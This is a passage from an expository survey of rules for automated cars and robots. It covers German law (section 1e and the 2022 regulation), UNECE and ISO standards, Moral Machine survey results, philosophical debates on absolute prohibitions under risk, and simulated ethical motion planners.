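Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Once harm is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to an animal or an object if this prevents injury to a person, as far as the technology allows. This is a lexicographic order, like the one Gerdes and Thornton proposed. Their ranking also puts pedestrians and cyclists above other vehicles, whereas Rule 7 does not rank people against each other. Under Rule 7, the software would have to estimate whether anyone in another vehicle would be hurt before swerving into it to avoid a cyclist.

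Rule 5 does single out vulnerable road users. Under it, manufacturers should make cars drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to this group. The rule applies before a crash, and the Commission wanted designers to prevent dilemmas by every available means, including better brakes, warning signals for people at risk and limits on where the cars may drive.

Rule 8 covers decisions between one human life and another. The Commission held that nobody can standardise these decisions, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question, because they depend on the actual situation and on how the people in it behave. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler asked whether a court should punish a driver who can no longer stop and can only choose whom to hit, and answered "certainly not". The Commission distinguished judging a driver from programming a car, because a court judges one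 person's reaction after the event, while a programmer decides in advance, with time to think, for every car that will run the software. It therefore did not think that the grounds for excusing a driver could readily be turned into code.

Whatever the car does in a dilemma, even if it only brakes in its lane, will follow from code that somebody wrote. Rule 8 contains a warning against claiming that the result is ethically unquestionable, but no guidance for engineers on which result to program.

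Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The Commission's members did not agree on how to reconcile these last two provisions.

In a judgment about hijacked aircraft, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would reduce them to mere instruments. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by algorithm?"), by von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), likewise tests crash priorities against fundamental rights, above all human dignity. The opposing argument was that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so a program that lowers the risk to every road user equally is also in the interest of the people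 it will eventually kill.

Swerving to hit fewer people can lower the average risk while raising the risk for some people. Suppose that in a city of a million people, ten times a year, a car that cannot stop is heading for five people on the road, with one person on the pavement beside them. If the cars stay on course, 50 people die each year. If they swerve, ten die. If everybody is equally likely to be in any of those places, swerving cuts each person's yearly risk from 50 in a million to 10 in a million. But someone who only ever walks on the pavement is in danger only if the cars swerve. The last sentence of Rule 9 protects this person by forbidding those who help create traffic risks to sacrifice people who do not.

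The Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It was more open, though still divided, about cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the car can only reduce how many of them it hits.

### What the law made binding

The German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Part of them became law in July 2021 as section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. Every car with an autonomous driving function must now have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

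- It must avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, such as health or property, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid harming one human life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

The legislature left out the ban on offsetting victims, but it did not create a duty to save the larger number either. The wording of section 1e could therefore allow a car either to stay on course towards five people or to swerve towards one, as long as it takes no account of who the people are. Most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids the swerve. The right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights arguably leaves more room for it, so a legislature elsewhere in Europe could decide differently.

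The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a binding regulation on approval and operation, sets out the details. Parliament last amended it in May 2026. The car must recognise road users, uninvolved third parties, animals and objects around it. It must then weigh the risks, predict how they will all move, and carry out a suitable manoeuvre.

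The prohibition covers fewer things than the car has to recognise. The car must avoid a collision with a road user or third party whenever it can do so by emergency braking, or by steering away without endangering its occupants or anyone else. Animals and things count only when the car weighs the risks. If the car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, another clause forbids it to treat the people outside as less important. Lawyers call this clause the "Mercedes rule", because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety first. The clause doesn't require the car to treat the people outside as more important either, so it does not settle what the car should do when the dangers are equal.

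The ministry's regulation also fixes one of the values that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set. When the software predicts how moving vehicles will behave, it assumes that they brake at no more than 10 m/s². With that value, the RSS formula gives a safe distance of 27 metres between two cars travelling at 72 km/h, up from the 22 metres calculated earlier for a front car braking at 8 m/s². Where the car has to give way, for instance at a pedestrian crossing, it must stay more than three seconds from a calculated impact with whoever has priority, which is about 42 metres at 50 km/h. A manufacturer may use a different figure if it justifies and documents the change.

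One limit protects people inside the vehicle but could endanger people outside. A shuttle with standing or unbelted passengers may normally accelerate at no more than 2.4 m/s². If this limit also applies to braking, a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h needs about 14.5 metres to stop once its brakes act, compared with just under 6 metres at 6 m/s². The regulation allows the vehicle to exceed the limit, depending on the danger to passengers and to others.

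The sensing condition has become a legal duty, so the sensors must register every person and object that matters for safe driving. In rain or smoke, the car must slow down, or stop if necessary, so that it can still avoid collisions. It must also recognise when road signs and markings are worn, damaged or missing, as a precaution for when the convention condition fails.

The licensing authority must withdraw approval if it cannot rule out that a vehicle endangers life or limb. Nobody can rule that out for any vehicle, so a strict reading of this rule would keep every driverless car off the road, as would Goodall's literal reading of the First Law. The test for approving an area of operation is more workable, because the standard is whether the vehicle would endanger people considerably more than ordinary local traffic does. For trials, the authority may exempt a vehicle from section 1e altogether,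 but somebody must be able to switch off the system at any time and override it on the spot.

A government bill from January 2026, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), adds European type approval as another way to admit such cars. It leaves the three requirements for the accident-avoidance system unchanged.

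### Other road texts and the standards for robots

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert group advised the European Commission in 2020 to deal with crash dilemmas through the distribution of risk and shared ethical principles. Distributing risk means looking at ordinary driving as well as crashes. A car that gives a cyclist more room lowers the cyclist's risk but slightly raises the risk to its own passengers, because it moves them closer to oncoming traffic. Over millions of passes, these small shifts determine which group is hurt more often.

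The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops international vehicle regulations, published guidelines in 2023 that compare an automated car with a model of a competent and careful driver. The test situations include another vehicle cutting in and a vehicle ahead slowing down. Suryana and colleagues call these situations ethically straightforward because everyone involved benefits if the car avoids the collision. The guidelines therefore don't need to rank people.

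Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar benchmark. It requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles, aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Neither this benchmark nor the UNECE's specifies whom a car should hit if it must hit someone. The international standard ISO 39003, from 2023, gives voluntary guidance on the ethical questions that designers should consider.

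Most robots in factories and homes can simply stop, a fallback that cars lack. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, protects people who work near them. Its 2025 edition includes two methods for spaces shared by people and robots. In the first, the robot keeps enough distance to stop before a person reaches it. Suppose an arm moves towards a worker at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then stops in another 0.3 seconds, while the worker walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. In those 0.4 seconds, the worker covers 0.64 metres and the arm 0.25 metres. The robot must start to react when the worker is at least 0.89 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor error.

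The other method permits contact but limits force and pressure, with different limits for different parts of the body. This rule forbids harm rather than collision. Gerdes and Thornton thought a car could not follow such a rule, but a slow robot arm can, because engineers can measure beforehand how hard it presses.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the standard for robots that assist people in daily life, mainly covers hazards to humans, but also covers hazards to domestic animals and property where appropriate.

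| Text | Protected class | Forbidden effect | Ranking | Exceptions | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMVI rules (2017) | People, animals, property | Sorting victims by personal features; sacrificing uninvolved people | People above animals and property | Programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable | No |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e (2021) | All legally protected interests | Avoidable harm; weighing lives by personal characteristics | Human life first | Approved trials | Yes |
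| The ministry's regulation (2022) | People outside the car, and its occupants | Avoidable collisions with people outside | People outside not below occupants | Collisions that neither braking nor safe steering can prevent; approved trials | Yes |
| European expert group (2020) | Groups of road users | Unfair distribution of risk | Shared principles, no fixed order | None listed | No |
| UNECE guidelines (2023) | Everyone in traffic | Driving less safely than a competent and careful driver | None | None listed | No |
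| UK Automated Vehicles Act (2024) | Everyone in traffic | Driving less safely than careful and competent drivers | None | None listed | Yes |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | People near industrial robots | Contact, or harmful force | None | Contact below the force limits | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | People; where appropriate, domestic animals and property | Harm | Mainly people | None listed | Voluntary standard |

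### What the public would choose

The best-known survey on these questions is the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in 2018. It showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked them to choose between two outcomes, each of which killed different people or animals. More than two million people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians.

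The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their strength varied between countries. For example, the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The preference for humans also had an exception: on average, respondents spared dogs slightly more often than characters labelled as criminals.

German law matches the first of these preferences, takes no position on the second and forbids a car to act on the third. Awad and colleagues compared their results with the Ethics Commission's rules. They thought that regulators who reject the public's preference for children should be ready to explain why, but they did not argue that regulators should adopt it.

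There are good reasons not to turn these results directly into rules. The participants chose to visit the website, so they are not a representative sample of any country. They also could not answer that the car should ignore age. If 60% of respondents think age is irrelevant and pick at random, 35% want to spare the child and 5% want to spare the older person, the child is spared in 65% of the choices. This looks like a clear majority for sparing children, although only 35% of respondents have that preference.

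Visitors also knew exactly who would die in each scenario. A real car can only estimate how likely it is to hit somebody and how badly that person is likely to be hurt, and its software cannot reliably recognise a person's profession.

The trolley format comes from philosophy, where it had a different purpose. Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the cases in the 1960s and 1970s. They took the right answer to each case for granted and looked for a principle that would explain it. They were puzzled that it seems acceptable to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one, but not to push a man in front of it to save the five. If such a change can reverse people's judgement, a preference for saving more lives in one type of scenario may not carry over to another.

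Surveys can also contradict each other. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Liu and Liu whose participants favoured cars programmed to protect their occupants at all costs, which the Mercedes rule forbids.

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair nevertheless defend the use of public opinion in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*. They present the debate through two fictional professors. Principia, who is trained in law and duty-based ethics, thinks that surveys trivialise the issues. Skeptico agrees that nobody should turn survey results into policy without reflection, but thinks the results still have some value. Paulo and Kirchmair want regulators to consider both moral theory and public opinion, partly because people will have to accept the cars on their streets, but they do not want the majority simply to decide.

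Their argument is stronger for some preferences than for others. Section 1e does not settle whether a car should save the larger number, and strong public support for doing so could help a legislature decide. A preference about age conflicts with a prohibition partly meant to protect people whom a majority might value less. Respondents to the same survey favoured children but also ranked some humans below dogs, which shows why a legislature might want such a prohibition.

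Hölzer also objects that the book lacks an engineer. He adds a third character, Technico, who asks how anyone would turn its recommendations into a working system. Hölzer thinks the book relies too much on the industry's promises when it assumes cars that can drive anywhere without human help. He also points out that Paulo and Kirchmair allow a car to be redirected towards fewer people while admitting that no explanation of why this is permissible has convinced many philosophers. Thomson herself later gave up the view that a bystander may divert the tram.

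Interviews about everyday driving avoid some of these problems. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. In one scenario, a car is behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. Solid double lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty and the passenger is due at an important meeting. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule, much as Gerdes and Thornton were. The experts were recruited through professional contacts and cannot represent the public, but their answers suggest that specialists can agree on a ban on harming people even when they differ on how strictly a car should follow other rules.

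### Children before a crash and during one

The preference for sparing children conflicts with section 1e, but the law gives children special protection in other respects. The German traffic rules, the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), require constant caution from everyone on the road. They also require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help. The regulation on driverless cars requires special care with speed outside schools, and stop laws for school buses give children similar protection. It might seem inconsistent to require extra care around children before a crash but ignore their age in the crash itself.

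The two can be reconciled in most cases, because extra care delays the passengers slightly, whereas a car that swerves away from a child into a pensioner kills one person to save another. If a child runs out 12 metres ahead, the car from the earlier example of the parked vans can stop in time from 30 km/h, but from 50 km/h it hits the child at about 41 km/h. Driving at 30 km/h instead of 50 along 300 metres of road outside a school adds about 14 seconds to the trip. The lower speed also protects an adult who steps out at the same place.

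The duty of care covers children and older people because both groups include people who may misjudge traffic or be unable to get out of the way in time. Since it covers older people too, it cannot rest on the idea that young lives are worth more.

When a car passes between two people, it is harder to separate driving carefully from choosing who bears the risk. Suppose a child is on the left pavement of a narrow street and an older man is on the right, and the car can leave a wide gap on only one side. The child has a 2% chance of stepping out and the man 0.5%, and the car can avoid whoever steps out on the wide side but not on the narrow side. If the car leaves the wide gap on the man's side, the chance of a collision is 2%. Leaving it on the child's side lowers the chance to 0.5%, but the man then bears all of it, so the car has shifted risk from a younger person to an older one before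 any crash has begun.

The German regulation seems to permit this, since the car has to predict how people will behave and age is evidence about behaviour. The car would give the same wide gap to a drunk adult who was equally likely to stumble into the road. But a car that favoured the child even when both people were equally likely to step out would be treating the child's life as worth more. Section 1e does not clearly forbid even this, because its ban on using personal characteristics applies only once harm to one life or another is unavoidable. Rule 9 has the same limit, so neither text covers the many small shifts of risk in ordinary driving. Slowing down would reduce the risk to both people, but the car would still have to choose a position on the road.

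Frailty creates a similar difficulty. An older person is more likely than a younger one to die in a collision at a given speed, so software that minimises expected deaths would tend to steer away from the older person and towards a healthy younger adult. Rule 9 forbids this when a crash is unavoidable, because it prohibits distinctions based on physical constitution. Frailty is still a good reason to drive slowly past a care home before any crash occurs.

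An engineer could respect the ban without finding the exact moment at which a crash becomes unavoidable. The software would use age to predict what a person will do, but never to set the penalty it assigns to hitting that person. The car could then slow down for children if its sensors recognise them, though detectors recognise children less reliably than adults. A child and a pensioner would count equally in every comparison of paths. This also closes the gap in the texts, since the same penalty applies in ordinary driving. However, the car would not act on the preference for sparing children that the Moral Machine recorded.

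Hölzer would remove most of these comparisons by making braking, instead of evasive action, the default in a crash. A car that brakes in its lane does not have to compare the age of the person ahead with that of the person on the pavement. But it would hit a child in its lane even when it could have swerved into an adult, and regulators would have to defend that outcome to a public that, judging by the Moral Machine results, would often have preferred the swerve.

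## Arguments for and against rules that only forbid

Many people think it is worse to injure somebody than to fail to help somebody already in danger. Philippa Foot, one of the philosophers behind the trolley cases, illustrated this with a rescue party in a jeep. In one version, the party is driving to save five people from a rising tide and leaves a sixth person elsewhere to die, because there is no time to save everyone. In the other, the sixth person is trapped on the only road, and the party can reach the five only by driving over him. Foot thought the party may leave him behind in the first case but may not drive over him in the second, even though either action would result in five people living and one dying.

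A protected-object rule enforces only the stricter of these two duties. It would stop the jeep from driving over the trapped man but would not require it to rescue anyone. Software that only adds up expected deaths cannot distinguish the two versions.

A short list of prohibitions is also easier to check than a system for comparing people. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) describes one such system, which sorts road users into six categories by age and by whether they are on foot or in a vehicle. Six categories make 15 pairs, and for each pair the car's choice may also depend on its speed and on how many people are in each place. A prohibition covering the same categories has only six entries, and a tester can put each kind of person in front of the car and see whether it stops. However, the software that recognises the people on the list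 is just as hard to inspect under either approach.

A car that follows the prohibition on harm never has to compare lives as long as one path spares everybody. Its designers can leave aside most of the questions in the Moral Machine experiment, such as whether a doctor should count for more than a criminal. But in traffic nobody can be sure that a path will spare everybody.

### Small risks that add up

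A car on an ordinary street has some chance of hitting a pedestrian, however carefully it drives. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) describes three ways an absolute rule could handle this risk. If the rule forbids every action that might break it, it forbids almost everything, and the car stays parked, as it would under Goodall's literal reading of the First Law. If the rule forbids only actions that are certain to break it, it hardly ever applies, because hardly anything is certain. The remaining option is to set a threshold of risk, so that the benefits of a trip can justify a risk below the threshold but nothing can justify one above it.

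Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against giving absolute rules a probability threshold. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose an absolute rule forbids killing him if he is innocent, but applies only when the chance that he is innocent is above 5%. If that chance is 4%, the rule permits the shot. If a second skier threatens ten other people and is just as likely to be innocent, the rule permits shooting him too. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is almost 8%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

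Driving repeats this problem on a much larger scale. If every pass by a pedestrian carries a 0.1% chance of hitting her, the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 passes is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

or 63%. No authority would license a car that bad, but a safer car only needs more passes to get there. If the chance is one in a million per pass, a fleet that makes a million passes a day has the same 63% chance of hitting somebody every day.

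A defender of the threshold might apply it to a whole series of actions instead of to each one. Huemer tests this idea on an absolute rule against punishing the innocent. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousand times smaller than the threshold, the chance of punishing at least one innocent person over millions of trials will exceed it, so the rule forbids having courts at all. An absolute rule against harming people would forbid any large fleet of cars for the same reason.

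Someone would also have to decide whose risks count toward the total. If everyone's count, Huemer points out, a jury needs stronger evidence to convict because other juries have already risked convicting innocent people. If only a person's own risks count, a juror who has served before needs stronger evidence than a new one. In the same way, a taxi at the end of its shift would have to pass a pedestrian more slowly than one that had just left the depot.

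Aboodi and colleagues, in a 2008 reply that Huemer cites, defend the threshold by basing the constraint on what each individual is entitled to object to. They argue that this avoids the paradox. A pedestrian can object to the risk that a car imposes on her, but not to the fleet's total risk, most of which falls on other people. Cars may then pass a thousand different people if each pass is acceptable on its own.

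A regulator could use a limit of this kind. Suppose 20 driverless cars pass a woman on her way to work every day, or 7,300 a year, and the regulator allows them together to impose a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 on her. Each pass may then carry a risk of about 1.4 in a billion. No car can work out this figure for itself, because it depends on how many other cars use her street, so the regulator would have to set it.

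A limit on each person's risk can still allow many deaths. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war in several ways, under a rule that nobody may face more than a 10% risk of wrongful death. The rule forbids him to shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. But it lets him destroy one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, and kill a million innocent people, because each inhabitant faces only a 10% risk. A carmaker could similarly fit cheaper sensors, causing more deaths in total without pushing anyone's risk above the limit. The regulator would therefore also need to limit the total number of victims, which brings back some of the counting that the prohibition was supposed to avoid.

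In *People in Suitcases*, Kowalczyk finds similar, serious problems in a theory that combines constraints on harming people with acting in everybody's interest where possible. The problems arise when somebody makes several decisions over time, and Kowalczyk concludes that a more consequentialist morality is better.

Huemer would give up the absolute rule and weigh each harm by its probability, so that if a harm that is certain counts against an action with weight W, a probability p of that harm counts with weight p × W. This is how a planner treats a soft constraint, and it means that a large enough benefit can justify any harm. Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that deontologists, who hold that an act can be wrong even when it would do the most good, should not multiply in this way. On this view, driving carefully past a pedestrian is a different kind of act from running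 her over, not a small fraction of it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses a compromise that first removes the options that score too poorly on duty and then picks the most valuable of the rest. Engineers can build this with a chance constraint, which discards every path whose estimated probability of a collision is too high. If the constraint applies to each manoeuvre separately, risks can still add up across a fleet.

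A rule could also avoid the problem by forbidding only intentional harm, since people usually know what they intend. Huemer thinks this fails for people, because someone who intends to harm a man may still be unsure whether the man is innocent. The rule would be useless for cars, because no motion planner aims at pedestrians. A car that ran over pedestrians because it drove too fast would never break the rule.

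A rule about conduct works better than a rule about outcomes. A car can always obey a limit on its own speed, like the one calculated earlier for passing parked vans, and can check beforehand whether it is complying. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety takes this form. The drawback is that a collision can still happen, for example because the road is more slippery than the designers assumed. Such a rule therefore guarantees less than "never hit a pedestrian", which is probably how the public will understand it.

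### The freezing robot

Mobile robots face the zero-risk version of this problem in crowds. Trautman and Krause called it the freezing robot problem in 2010, and Zheng and colleagues mention the same problem for cars under the name Frozen Robot Problem.

Suppose a robot has to cross a 10-by-10-metre hall with 20 people in it, and predicts where each person might be in three seconds. If the uncertainty grows by half a metre per second in every direction, each person could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 1.5 metres, an area of about 7 square metres. If the people stand at random positions, their circles together cover around 70% of the floor. The planner finds no path that is certain to stay clear, so the robot stands still or makes pointless detours.

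Better predictions of each person's path do not fully solve this. In a dense crowd there may be no gap wide enough for the robot until somebody makes one. People get through crowds because others adjust their steps to let them pass. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the robot's and people's movements together, so that the robot can count on some cooperation. The robot can then get across, but whether it obeys its rule against touching anyone depends on other people making room, and a toddler or somebody looking at a phone may not.

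### When every path hits somebody protected

A ban on hitting people does not determine whom to hit when every remaining path would hit someone. The slack variables described earlier will produce a choice, but that choice depends on penalties a designer has already set. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several policies for such cases.

Davnall argued in 2020 that the car should brake in a straight line. Braking and steering share the tyres' grip, so a car that uses 60% of its grip to steer has 80% left for braking. (The forces act at right angles and combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle.) Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h can brake at 8 m/s² and has 10 metres left. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits the person ahead at 21 km/h. If it swerves towards somebody equally far away, it can brake at only 6.4 m/s² and hits that person at 29 km/h. Swerving also makes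 a skid more likely. This is a good argument against swerving from one person into another, but not against swerving into an empty space.

Hübner and White argued in 2018 that a car should spare people who are not involved in the dangerous situation. Somebody on the pavement would have a stronger claim to be spared than somebody on the road, as in the last sentence of the German Ethics Commission's Rule 9. The car could then choose only among people who are already part of the danger, including its own passengers. It is difficult to decide who is involved, since a woman waiting at the kerb to cross is on the pavement but will soon be on the road.

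Evans and colleagues propose the Ethical Valence Theory, which starts from three duties: the car must not endanger its passengers, must not endanger other road users, and must obey traffic law. A separate module weighs people against each other only when every available action breaks at least one of these duties, so the theory works as a fallback for a set of prohibitions. In the module, every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger the worse their injury would be. Each also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable society would find it to protect them. A "moral profile" then determines how the car balances its passengers against everyone else.

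Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a car carrying three people. It can swerve left into an oncoming car with two people inside, continue straight into a pedestrian under 18, or swerve right into a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the car's passengers the lowest. Under the first profile, risk-averse altruism, the car protects the road user with the highest valence unless this puts its passengers at severe risk. Under the second, threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

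At 54 km/h, all three collisions count as severe. The altruistic profile therefore switches to protecting the passengers and drives into the young pedestrian, while the egoistic profile switches to protecting others and drives into the wall. At 27 km/h, hitting the wall or the pedestrian no longer counts as severe, and each profile makes the opposite choice. The limit for hitting the wall is an impact speed of 28 km/h, so a small difference in speed can decide whether the altruistic car hits the pedestrian or the wall. A regulator who approved a profile because of its name could therefore get very different behavior from what they expected.

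Evans and colleagues also publish the harm scores behind these choices, weighted by the probability that the car ends up on a neighbouring path. Adding up the scores shows which choice would minimise total harm in the same scenario. The result depends on whether the software counts each vehicle once or counts every person inside it.

| Policy | Hits at 54 km/h | Hits at 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Always brake in lane | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
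| Spare the uninvolved | No answer if everybody on the road is involved | No answer if everybody on the road is involved |
| Ethical Valence Theory, risk-averse altruism | Pedestrian | Wall |
| Ethical Valence Theory, threshold egoism | Wall | Pedestrian |
| Lowest total harm, each vehicle counted once | Wall | Wall |
| Lowest total harm, every person counted | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |

The scores are rough and depend mainly on the change in speed during a collision. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that injuries are hard to estimate, as Gerdes and Thornton had pointed out. Their example also assumes that the car can locate everyone exactly. The ranks in this example use age, which section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act forbids a car to consider in such a choice. Evans and colleagues suggest that a car might comply with this kind of ban if it ranked people only by how vulnerable their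 type of road user is.

Even if designers agreed on a list of policies, somebody would have to choose one. Tomislav Bracanović argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky, 2019), a themed issue of the *Hungarian Philosophical Review*, that this choice should not be left to the car's user. He expects most people to choose a setting that saves the passengers, whatever the harm to others. In one poll he cites, 64% of participants would have sacrificed a child to save themselves. In other research, people wanted everybody to have cars that keep casualties low, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them.

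Bracanović draws on an argument by Gogoll and Müller that letting drivers choose their car's setting would make everyone less safe. Drivers willing to risk their own lives to save a larger number of people would notice that others were taking advantage of them and switch to the selfish setting too. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require every car to minimise the harm to all people affected.

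Bracanović rejects this as well. He compares it to a hospital that kills a healthy visitor and uses his organs to save five patients. Most utilitarians reject that practice, even though it saves more lives than it takes, because people would be afraid to go to hospital. Bracanović thinks people would be similarly afraid of cars that might sacrifice them. The comparison is imperfect, since traffic already kills people at random without causing general terror. He considers this objection and answers that people may care about other things more than about their chances of survival, but he offers no evidence of how afraid they would be.

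Bracanović proposes that cars have no ethics settings, meaning no rules that let them choose one life over another. He expects such cars to kill more people than cars under a state-mandated setting but fewer than cars with selfish settings, and he thinks avoiding the moral damage justifies the extra deaths. He gives no data for either expectation. He also does not say what a car with no ethics settings should do when it can't stop. If it just brakes, his proposal amounts to Davnall's.

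Braking in lane is the most natural fallback for a rule that only forbids. It needs less information than the other policies and does not steer the car towards anyone who was safe. It will sometimes kill more people than necessary, and whoever adopts it should say so openly.

### Routine driving

Himmelreich argued in 2018 that philosophers should worry less about such dilemmas and more about everyday traffic, such as how a car approaches a crossing when its view is blocked or turns across oncoming traffic. A car rarely faces a dilemma in which it can identify all its options and still has enough control to choose between them. But a fleet approaches crossings thousands of times a day, and every car in it follows the same policy.

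The calculation for the row of parked vans supports him. The policies in the table differ only once someone has stepped out too close for the car to stop, whereas a lower approach speed often prevents that situation. Designers still need a policy for dilemmas, but refining it will probably save fewer lives than choosing a good speed.

Rules that only forbid also have a weakness in routine driving. If a car must stay at least 1 metre from cyclists, passing at 1.01 metres and passing at 2 metres both comply, although the second is much safer for the cyclist. The rule does not rank them, so the planner will choose whichever is faster or smoother. Dividing the risk that the rule allows among different people requires another method, such as the risk-sharing planner that Geisslinger and colleagues tested in simulation.

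### Whether a machine can merely allow harm

The moral case for rules that only forbid depends on the difference between doing harm and allowing it, which may not apply to a machine. A human driver who panics and freezes does nothing, at least in one sense. A driverless car has no equivalent, because holding its lane is as much a software command as swerving, and its designers chose both responses in advance.

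Harming somebody seems worse than failing to help partly because of the attitude of the person who acts. Someone who pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway tram treats him as a tool, but a robot that pushes him has no attitude towards him. If the attitude were all that made the push wrong, a robot could permissibly do what a human may not, and anyone who wanted the man on the tracks could send a robot to push him.

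The solution is to base the rule on the victim's claim not to be harmed. The man on the bridge has a claim not to be pushed off it, whether by a person or a robot. "Never hit a pedestrian" protects the same kind of claim, so it makes sense even if the car intends nothing. The designers do have intentions, and they are responsible if they build a machine that pushes people off bridges.

This answer preserves the prohibition, but it doesn't show that a car that stays in its lane merely lets people die. In her 1967 paper, Foot discussed the driver of a runaway tram who can steer towards five people or one. She thought his duty not to injure the five conflicts with his duty not to injure the one, so he should do the least injury he can. Thomson later decided that a bystander may not turn the tram, but she still thought the driver may. A driverless car is more like the driver than the bystander,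 because the car itself is the danger and a company sent it out, so if it brakes in its lane and runs over two people, it has killed them.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm supports a rule that forbids harm without requiring rescue, but it does not justify making a car hit two people in its lane instead of one on the pavement. Justifying braking in lane requires another reason, such as the limited grip of the tyres or the claim of the person on the pavement not to have the danger redirected at her.

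Even the lack of a duty to rescue is harder to justify for a machine than for a person. People are allowed to refuse a dangerous rescue largely because it would risk their own lives. If an empty delivery van could save a cyclist by blocking a lorry's path, only the risk to property would count against the attempt. The better objection is that the van could misjudge the lorry's path and cause a second crash, or react to a false positive and drive into traffic when nobody was in danger.

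These are good reasons not to program dramatic rescues, but they hardly apply to help that involves little effort or risk. An empty taxi that detects someone lying in the road could stop at a safe distance, switch on its hazard lights and alert remote assistance. A rule that only forbids harm would also allow it to drive around the person and carry on.

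## Simulations and laboratory trials of cars and robots under such rules

Several research groups have built planners that forbid or weigh harm and run them in simulated traffic. The simulator gives the planner the positions of everyone nearby, sometimes with a little noise, so these trials test the planner's choices, not whether real sensors would have detected a pedestrian in time. Most of the planners weigh risks against each other. Outright bans have been studied less, and the most direct trial of one measured lost travel time, not injuries.

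### What a ban costs in travel time

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, separate a car's task from its ethical rule. The task is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the car always knows its current state, chooses an action, and reaches each possible next state with a known probability. The planner searches for the policy (a choice of action for every state) that completes the trip fastest. The ethical rule is an extra constraint on that search. For a ban, the designer lists a set F of forbidden states and requires

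$$T(s,\pi(s),f)=0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } f \text{ in } F$$

where T is the probability that the action π(s), taken in state s, leads to f. The car may never do anything that has even a small chance of ending in a forbidden state, however much time it would save.

The constraint applies to the whole policy, so the planner can account for it many steps ahead. Svegliato and colleagues call governors like Arkin's myopic because they evaluate only the immediate reaction at each step. Such a governor could let a car turn into a crowded street and restrict it only once it was there.

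The test city has streets, county roads and highways with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph. On each road, the car has a 20% chance of meeting heavy pedestrian traffic and otherwise meets light traffic. It then drives at the limit or 10 mph above or below it. Svegliato and colleagues compared two bans with a budget of penalties for neglected duties and a rule that allows only actions found in examples of good driving. They measured how much worse each car did on three trips than a car with no ethical rule.

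| Rule | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never drive above the limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Also never drive at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Penalty budget of 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Penalty budget of 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Copy cautious driving | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Copy cautious driving, and avoid highways and populated places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

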